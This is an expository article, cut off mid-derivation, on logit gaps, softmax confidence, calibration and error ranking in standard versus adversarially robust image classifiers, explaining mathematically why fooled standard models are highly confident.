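# Logit Confidence on Misclassified Inputs in Standard and Robust Models

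## Logits, confidence and what counts as a reliable signal

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks that end by computing a raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the model's answer, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Users commonly treat the probability of the winning class as the model's confidence, but a large logit does not guarantee that the answer is right.

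That reading fails badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model misclassifies them. Suppose a standard model, trained on unaltered photographs, and a robust model, trained to resist such changes, both recognise a photograph of a frog, but both answer "deer" after a small change to the pixels. The standard model might have a logit of 14 for deer and 4 for frog, so its confidence in the wrong answer is above 99.9%. The robust model might have 1.3 for deer and 1.2 for frog, so it barely favours deer. Published results show the same pattern. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported a digit-reading network that got 89.4% of altered images wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared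 71 robust image classifiers with standard counterparts and found the robust ones consistently less confident in their mistakes.

### From logits to probabilities

Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$. Softmax gives that class the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The ratio of the probabilities of classes $a$ and $b$ is $e^{z_a - z_b}$, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit gap, $g$, is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits. With two classes, the confidence is exactly $1/(1+e^{-g})$. With more classes, the same gap allows a range of confidences, because the classes below the runner-up also receive some probability. Confidence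 is lowest when all of them have the same logit as the runner-up.

| Logit gap | Odds of top class over runner-up | Confidence, two classes | Lowest confidence, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Logits of 14 and 4 therefore give the same probabilities as 10 and 0, or 1,010 and 1,000. Ten logits that all equal 500 give the same uniform probabilities as ten that all equal 0, so "the logits are near zero" describes confidence only if it refers to the gaps between logits, not their individual values. The exception is a two-class model with a single logit $z$, where the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.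 This is softmax with the other class's logit fixed at zero, so $z$ is itself the gap between the classes, and a value near zero does indicate low confidence.

In practice, the largest logit and the gap tend to shrink together under robust training. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* that both are smaller on average in robust models, where the distribution of gaps peaks at zero and gaps seldom exceed five.

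The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. It equals the gap when the model's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the margin is negative, and its size equals the gap only if the true class came second. A small gap does not imply that the model was nearly right, because a fooled model can have two wrong classes nearly tied at the top and the true class far below, which gives a small gap but a large negative margin. The gap is a candidate warning signal because it needs only the model's output, whereas the margin requires the correct label, which is not available when the model is in use.

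Standard classifiers often fall at the high-confidence end of the table. For example, *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop people copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The median combined probability of the other nine classes was below one in a million, which implies a median gap of at least 13.8. Yet between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, were close calls with a gap below 1.

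Temperature is a number $T$ by which all the logits are divided before applying softmax, which also divides the gaps between them by $T$. At $T = 5$, a gap of 10 becomes 2, and a two-class confidence of 99.995% drops to 88%. A very high temperature pushes all the probabilities towards an equal share, and a temperature close to zero pushes the top one towards certainty. Temperature does not change the order of the logits, so it can shift confidence to almost any level without changing the predicted class or the accuracy. This rescaling can also affect attacks that work through the probabilities.

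### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An attack must be limited in how much it can change an image, because otherwise it could simply replace a frog with a deer. The limit is usually a cap $\epsilon$ on how much any single pixel may change. On CIFAR-10, a common cap is 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which people barely notice. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget and allow for other measures of size, such as the overall length of the change. Any claim that a model is robust is relative to such a budget.

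The attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the model's loss the most. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. For two classes and a margin of $m$, it equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is nearly 0 at a margin of 10, about 0.69 at 0, and about 10 at −10.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step method. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and moved every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ that way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the budget, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the cap, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the pulling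 back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the true label. The attacker needs access to the model's gradients, so PGD is a white-box attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes it as the standard attack of its kind, though researchers who want to claim robustness now run an ensemble of attacks.

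Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights so that the altered images get their true labels.

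Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice the "worst" change means the worst one that PGD found. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that attacks that follow gradients are unlikely to find a much worse change, but it does not rule out an isolated, much worse point that gradients never lead to.

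The robust CIFAR-10 network of 2017 was trained against 7 PGD steps and tested against 20. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% of attacked ones. A standard network can reach about 95% on unaltered images, but in the experiments of Seguin and colleagues, a standard network's accuracy under strong attack was zero. The 2017 network was therefore robust only in a relative sense, since it still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. The contrast between the two kinds of model concerns the logits on those errors.

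### Calibration

People who ask whether confidence is reliable may have either of two properties in mind, and a score can have one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should get about 80 of them right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

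$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. Dividing the logits by a single well-chosen temperature reduced the calibration error to 1.3%. One temperature can therefore remove much of the miscalibration on ordinary data without correcting any misclassifications.

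ECE has weaknesses that matter for confident mistakes. The binned figure is only an approximation, and Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate the true quantity with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. A more practical problem is that ECE can hide rare errors made with high confidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, prove that it can stay below one divided by the number of predictions, however extreme the confidence on a wrong answer becomes. If a model gives 10,000 answers with near-total confidence and one is wrong, the ECE is only about 0.01 percentage points, even though the confidence scores don't distinguish the wrong answer from the others.

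If a strong attack makes a model misclassify every input, accuracy is zero in every confidence bin and the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the model's average confidence. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret whenever accuracy is below 50%. Standard models fall below that level under attack, and so do some robust ones.

### Error ranking

The other property is error ranking, which is how well a score places wrong answers below right ones, whatever its scale. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) describes the ideal as a score that would let one discard predictions from the least reliable upwards and remove every wrong answer before any right one. Selective classification relies on error ranking, since the model answers only when its score passes a threshold.

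The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher, so a user who trusts the most confident predictions does worse than one who picks predictions at random.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, distinguish the two properties with an example in which two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same.

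- Model A is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on everything. Its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, because the score is the same on right and wrong answers.
- Model B is right only 40% of the time. It reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, which is dreadful, and its AUROC is 1.

If an investor ignores every prediction that Model B makes at 0.4 confidence, 40% of the predictions remain and none are wrong. No threshold is useful for Model A, but it is much better for an investor who cannot abstain and needs calibrated probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a score that never rises above 0.001 can still have an AUROC of 1.

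AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a transformation that preserves that order does not change it, as Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove. Temperature cannot change the error ranking when there are two classes, but it can when there are more, because it preserves the order of the logits within one input but not the order of confidences between inputs. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is given two photographs. In the first, the top class leads one rival by 1 and the other eight are far behind, so the confidence is 73%. In the second, the top class leads nine tied rivals by 3, so the confidence is 69%. At a temperature of 0.5, the confidences become 88% and 98%, which reverses the order of the photographs. Galil and colleagues tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, and found that temperature scaling generally improved AUROC.

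It also matters which answers are compared. Grabinski and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on attacked images, and also compared right answers on clean images with wrong answers on attacked ones. The first comparison tests whether confidence separates failed attacks from successful ones, while the second is closer to what an attack detector does. A good ranking does not guarantee a better final result. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, treats as a separate question whether acting on the flagged answers improves the decisions.

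### Over-confidence

Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as the mean confidence on wrong answers, and under-confidence as the mean of one minus the confidence on right answers. Ideally both would be zero, but over-confidence cannot reach zero with softmax because the top class always has at least an equal share of the probability, which is 50% with two classes and 10% with ten.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still over-confident on its errors. Model A is an example: its over-confidence is 0.95 because it assigns 0.95 confidence to every input, including the few it misclassifies. Low over-confidence alone does not make a score useful. A model that assigned 50% confidence to every input would have low over-confidence, but its scores could not be used to rank its predictions. Confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, by enough to tell them apart.

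Over-confidence is averaged only over a model's mistakes, so two models' figures usually describe different sets of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a digit-recognition network on their own one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on such images to 17.9%, from 89.4% for the standard version. Its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. That is 16.2 percentage points below the standard network's 97.6%, but the smaller set of failures may well have contained harder images.

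## Why a standard model is confident when it is fooled

A standard model can be confidently wrong after an attack only if its logits are large and a small change to the input can move the margin from well above zero to well below it. Ordinary training tends to produce large logits, and when an input has thousands of pixels, an attacker can combine many small changes to shift the margin that far.

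### Why logits grow during training

Logits grow because the cross-entropy loss always rewards a larger margin. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Training therefore pushes the true class's logit up and the rest down, by amounts that shrink as the model becomes more certain. These amounts never reach zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the gap is infinite. With two classes and a margin of 10, the derivative is about 0.00005 in size, which is tiny but still pushes the logits apart.

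The logits settle only if something opposes this push. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, opposes it, and so do training examples that the model gets wrong, because larger weights increase the loss on them. But the data may be separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling the last layer's weights then doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

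Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier in this situation. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. At a large margin $u$ the derivative is close to $e^{-u}$, and a quantity that grows at the rate $e^{-u}$ grows like $\log t$. For the training examples closest to the boundary, a thousand times more steps add about 7 to the margin.

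*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, stresses the difference between the scale of the weights and their direction. Late in training, the scale keeps increasing while the direction slowly approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. For a linear classifier like this one, the predicted class depends only on the direction, but the confidence also depends on the scale.

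Growth in scale makes errors more confident. If a test example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, its margin goes to minus infinity at the same logarithmic rate as the other margins rise. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Dividing the loss by the error rate gives a ceiling on the average loss per wrong answer, since right answers also contribute some loss. That ceiling rose from about 4.2 to 13.3, and a loss of 13.3 means that the true class has a probability of roughly one in 570,000. The network was therefore probably much more confident in its remaining errors.

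The theorem covers linear models and extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the rest of the network has settled. It also depends on the training method, since the popular optimiser Adam does not converge to the same direction. But separable data leave the loss without a finite minimum in any network whose last layer can grow freely.

*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi et al., 2026) describes the same mechanism. Under cross-entropy, easy examples keep contributing to the gradient after the model is already confident about them, which inflates their logits and margins. The paper proposes a loss that gives easy examples less weight and adds an "unknown" class. It also reports that changing the loss alone can make a model under-confident, so logit growth comes from a common training recipe rather than from neural networks as such.

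### Overconfidence on ordinary data

In 2017, results from Guo and colleagues suggested that over-confidence accompanies higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the average confidence of a 110-layer ResNet, a then-modern convolutional design, was well above its accuracy. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay, although they did not claim to have shown causes. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment above, test loss rose during part of training while test error fell, in this case from 29% to 27%. They attributed the rise in loss to the same growth in confidence.

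Later networks did not continue the trend. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included two architectures without convolutions, MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Differences in model size and amount of pretraining data did not fully explain the result. For one family of ResNets, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration, while training for longer made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most.

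*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were instead under-confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for a Vision Transformer. The study could not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and regularisation. It also warns against generalising from ImageNet. When the researchers retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older networks.

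Accurate networks are therefore not always over-confident on ordinary data. However, these studies tested ordinary, corrupted or unusual inputs, not inputs that an attacker had optimised against the model. A model can be slightly under-confident on clean photographs and still be very confident when fooled, because an attack can move the logits much further than ordinary variation does.

### High confidence far from the training data

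One well-known theorem appears to offer a more general explanation. It concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

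$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

Multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some class. This requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which holds for practically any trained network.

In the proof, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. Each region is convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From then on the logits change at constant rates. Almost always, one class has a higher rate than all the others, so its lead grows without limit. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only slows this growth.

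Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for those trained on digit images. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers clipped the values to that range, standard networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

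But the theorem does not explain why a change of 8 brightness levels makes a model confidently classify a frog as a deer. It describes what happens infinitely far away in a fixed direction, whereas an adversarial example lies very close to an ordinary image. The paper notes that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their pixel values are bounded, and calls adversarial examples a "related but different problem". The theorem also holds for both standard and robust ReLU networks, so it cannot explain why the two differ when they are fooled. Explaining that difference requires knowing how quickly the logits change near the original image.

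### How far an attack moves the margin

Suppose that a model classifies an input correctly with a margin of $m$, and that the largest drop in the margin an attacker can cause within the budget is $D$. The margin after the attack is $m - D$. If $D$ is less than $m$, the model is still right. If $D$ is greater than $m$, the attack succeeds, and the winning class leads the true class by

$$D - m$$

With two classes, this lead is the logit gap, so it determines the confidence in the wrong answer. The gap may be smaller than the lead when there are more classes.

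The relation is exact for any classifier. Multiplying all the logits by 3 makes both $m$ and $D$ three times as large. The same changes to the same inputs still fool the model, but the wrong class now leads by three times as much. Scaling up the logits therefore makes a model more confident when it is fooled, without making it easier to fool.

One can estimate $D$ by treating the logits as linear functions of the input within the budget. A change $\delta$ then alters the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival $k$ by the sum, over all pixels, of $\delta_i$ times the $i$-th entry of $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k$. To reduce the lead as much as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts the true class. This gives

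$$D \approx \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Because $D$ is a sum over pixels, it can be large even if each pixel barely changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $a$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon a n$, which grows with $n$ although no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the images ImageNet models process often have about 150,000. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel. The formula is exact for logistic regression, a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which their attack raised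 to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, so the estimate may be less accurate for them. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) tests this by rearranging the formula to predict the smallest budget that would change each image's class, which is the lead divided by the L1 norm. It then compares the predicted accuracy under attack with the measured accuracy.

| Model and budget | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, two attacks |
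|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 8/255 | 0% | 13.3% and 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 55.0% | 56.2% and 55.6% |
| Handwritten digits, standard, 0.3 | 0% | 7.1% and 0.2% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarially trained, 0.3 | 56.7% | 95.3% and 95.4% |

The estimate is close for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and poor for the adversarially trained digit network, whose budget is almost a third of the range from black to white. In every row, the formula predicts more successful attacks than the experiment found. This could be because the logits change less steeply further from the image, or because the attacks missed some adversarial examples.

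In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tracked the logits as they increased the size of the change to the image. For small changes, the logits varied almost linearly, and the linear formula predicted well when the top two would cross. In more than 95% of successful one-step attacks with budgets below 50 brightness levels, the class ranked second on the clean image was the first to overtake the top class. Images with a small gap between the top two logits therefore tended to change class first.

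*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed a network's linear regions along the line between an image and its adversarial version, and found that the line crosses many of them, more than a line in a random direction does. The linear explanation therefore cannot be literally true, since that would require both images to lie in the same region. A function can still change at a fairly steady overall rate across many regions if the slopes in neighbouring regions are similar. This overall rate is what matters for $D$, and the experiments of Cubuk and Shafahi and their colleagues provide evidence about it. The formula is best used as an approximation for small budgets, but $D - m$ itself does not depend on linearity.

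The linear estimate also shows how quickly hesitation turns into confidence. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the budget at which the wrong class draws level. The wrong class's lead at a larger budget $\epsilon$ is then

$$D - m \approx m\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon^*} - 1\right)$$

When a perturbation is twice as large as the one needed to reach the decision boundary, the wrong class leads by as much as the right one did originally. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes this geometrically for a linear classifier. Moving an image straight to the boundary leaves the classifier undecided, and moving it the same distance again, to its mirror image on the other side, makes the classifier as confident in the wrong class as it originally was in the right one.

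The usual budgets are far more than twice what is needed to fool a model on many images. Cubuk and colleagues found that a budget of 0.2 brightness levels lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet model they tested by 10 to 25 percentage points. A budget of 8 levels is 40 times as large.

### Two classifiers on the same task

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes an artificial task that shows where a large $D$ can come from. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the label most of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly related to the label. Together, the weak features identify the label almost perfectly, so a standard classifier relies on them. An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can make all the weak ones indicate the wrong label. The paper proves that if the strong feature is right 95% of the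 time, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack.

Replacing their two-valued strong feature with a continuous one lets us calculate confidence too. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature $s$ has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.5. Each of 1,000 weak features $x_i$ has a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1, and all the features are independent given the label. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

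With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and its sign gives the answer. The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by twice its mean for $y = 1$ divided by its variance, which gives

$$z = 8s + 0.2\sum_{i=1}^{1000} x_i$$

For inputs with $y = 1$, the strong feature contributes 8 on average and the weak features together contribute 20, so the mean logit is 28. Its standard deviation is about 7.5, and the classifier is right on 99.99% of inputs.

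The attacker now lowers every feature by 0.2. This reduces the strong feature's contribution by 1.6 and the weak features' combined contribution by 40, so $D$ is 41.6. The mean logit drops from 28 to −13.6, a confidence of over 99.99% in the wrong class. The classifier now classifies only about 3.5% of inputs correctly. Logits vary around the mean, but the classifier is more than 99% confident in the wrong class on about 89% of all attacked inputs. Randomly raising or lowering each feature by 0.2 would typically move the logit by only about 2.

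A second classifier uses only the strong feature, so its logit is $8s$. It is right on 97.7% of clean inputs, slightly less often than the standard classifier. The attack can move its logit by only 1.6, and its accuracy under attack is 94.5%. When the classifier gets a clean input right, the logit for the true class starts above zero, so the attack cannot push it below −1.6. Its confidence in the wrong answer is therefore at most $1/(1+e^{-1.6})$, or 83%. Adversarial training similarly makes the logits less sensitive to small changes.

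| Change allowed per feature | Standard: mean logit for $y=1$ | Standard: accuracy | Strong feature only: accuracy | Strong feature only: highest confidence when fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 99.99% | 97.7% | – |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 83% | 96.4% | 69% |
| 0.2 | −13.6 | 3.5% | 94.5% | 83% |
| 0.27 | −28.2 | below 0.01% | 92.8% | 90% |

With an attack budget of 0.27, attacked inputs from one class have almost exactly the same logit distribution as clean inputs from the other, so nobody could detect the attack from the standard classifier's logit, whatever threshold they chose.

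The standard classifier is perfectly calibrated on clean data. Its logit equals the log odds that the label is 1 given the features, so temperature scaling would leave it unchanged. Its confidence is wrong under attack because it is calibrated for the clean distribution of inputs, and the attacker has changed that distribution. The attack lowers the weak features by 0.2, which moves their mean from 0.1 to −0.1, their mean for the other class.

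The 83% limit applies only to inputs that the second classifier got right before the attack. This classifier misclassifies 2.3% of clean inputs, and the attack makes it more confident in those errors. For example, the attack lowers a true-class logit of −4 to −5.6, which raises the confidence in the wrong class from 98.2% to 99.6%. These existing errors make up about 42% of the classifier's errors under attack, so an average over all errors overstates its confidence when the attack fools it.

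### Does the example resemble real images?

The example explains confident errors in photographs only if standard image models also rely on many weak features. Tsipras and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, whereas the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by giving it only the well-correlated pixels. These results support the explanation for a simple model and dataset, but a deep network's features are harder to list and test individually.

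*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in the original task are not proper adversarial examples, and the same objection applies to the version here. After the attacker has shifted the weak features, an input with those values is far more likely to belong to the other class, so the standard classifier draws the right conclusion from the input. This counts as an error only because we assume the label stays fixed. That assumption is easier to defend for photographs, because people can see that the picture still shows a frog. For the analogy with photographs to work, the weak features must correspond to patterns that help predict the class in ordinary photographs but that people do not notice or rely on.

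*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. It argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to the data, because images from different classes in standard benchmarks are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If that is right, standard networks could do without fragile features, but ordinary training does not teach them to. This would not weaken the explanation of confidence, which requires only that standard networks use such features.

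### How the attacker's goal affects confidence

$D$ is the largest drop in the margin that an attacker can cause. Not every attack is designed to cause a drop that large, but projected gradient descent (PGD) is, because it maximises the loss. Once the wrong class has a clear lead, each further unit of lead adds about one unit of loss, so PGD keeps pushing the logits apart after the model's answer has changed.

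Other attacks, called minimum-norm attacks, look for the smallest change that produces an error. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that they usually stop inside the budget, while loss-maximising attacks typically use all of it. *AttackBench* (2024) also distinguishes attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class within a fixed budget from those that look for the closest adversarial example. *Alternating Objectives* calls loss-maximising attacks "minimum-confidence" because they reduce confidence in the true class, whereas *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls them "maximum-confidence" because they increase confidence in a wrong one.

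In the artificial task, a change of about 0.135 per feature brings the average input to the standard classifier's decision boundary. If an attacker stops just past the boundary, the classifier gives a wrong answer with just over 50% confidence. With a change of 0.2 per feature, its confidence in the wrong answer is over 99.99%. A low-confidence error is therefore evidence of robustness only if the attacker was maximising the loss, and comparisons between models need to use the same perturbation budget.

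Some attacks let the attacker choose the confidence. *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018), a study of how to protect images from recognition, describes two well-known methods. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest boundary and stops as soon as the class changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that also reduces

$$f(x) = \max\left(z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k,\; -\kappa\right)$$

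The first term is the margin. Once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, a larger lead does not reduce $f$, so there is no benefit to changing the image more. The attack stops close to a tie when $\kappa = 0$, whereas $\kappa = 50$ sets a target lead of 50, which requires a larger change to the image.

*ML-LOO* (2019), a study of how to detect adversarial examples, used those two settings to produce low-confidence and high-confidence errors. It did the same with PGD by setting $\epsilon$ to 0.005 or 0.03. Three existing detection methods failed on a mixture of low- and high-confidence examples, so a detector that works against one attack setting may not work against another.

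At the other extreme, an attacker can push the logits far beyond any that natural images produce. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet classified it as a radio. The only limit on the change was that the pixel values had to be valid. Three versions had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, yet the softmax confidence was 1 for all of them. In the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

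Softmax hides differences between large logit gaps because computers store probabilities with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples during an iterative attack and found that average confidence reached almost 100% after a couple of steps, while the largest logit kept rising. In such cases, an unusually large logit is a sign of tampering.

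An attacker can also keep the confidence low while making the logits very large. Ozbulak and colleagues did this by raising the logits of two wrong classes together. The confidence stayed at about 0.6, even as the altered images became more likely to fool a second network that the attack had not used. These images had a small logit gap but a large negative margin, so someone who looked only at the softmax confidence would have wrongly concluded that they were barely misclassified.

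## Why a robust model's logits stay small when it is fooled

Ordinary training can keep enlarging a network's logits because the network usually fits all its training images. A network in adversarial training gets some of its attacked training images wrong, at least until late in training, and larger logits increase the loss on those errors, which limits how far the logits grow. Limiting their size does not by itself make the network harder to fool, because that requires logits that change less when the image changes.

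### The cost of confident errors

Suppose there are two classes and that, after the attack, the true class leads by $s$ on 70% of the training images and trails by $s$ on the other 30%. Scaling the logits changes $s$ but not which images are wrong. The average loss is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-s}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{s})$$

The loss is 0.69 at $s=0$, falls to 0.61 at $s=0.85$, then rises to 1.51 at $s=5$ and 3.00 at $s=10$. At the minimum, the model's confidence is 70%, the same as its accuracy on the attacked images. If only one image in 1,000 were wrong, the best $s$ would be 6.9. If no images were wrong, the loss would keep falling as $s$ grew.

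Shafahi and colleagues also attribute the small gaps of robust networks to lower accuracy under attack, which means that less certain outputs minimise the loss. A robust network can make many errors even on its training images. When Seguin and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, it still misclassified 19.6% of its training images without an attack. Its worst-case error on the training set must be at least as high, since an attacker can leave an image unchanged.

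Smaller logits reduce the loss on errors but don't prevent them. To prevent errors, training has to reduce $D$, the largest drop in the margin that an attacker can cause, relative to the margin $m$. This also limits confidence when an attack does succeed, because the wrong class then leads by $D - m$.

The artificial task from the previous section, with its strong feature $s$ and 1,000 weak ones, shows both changes. For two normally distributed classes with opposite means, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, derive the classifier with the lowest possible loss under attack. When the features are independent, its weight for feature $i$ is

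$$w_i = \frac{2(\mu_i - \delta_i)}{\sigma_i^2}$$

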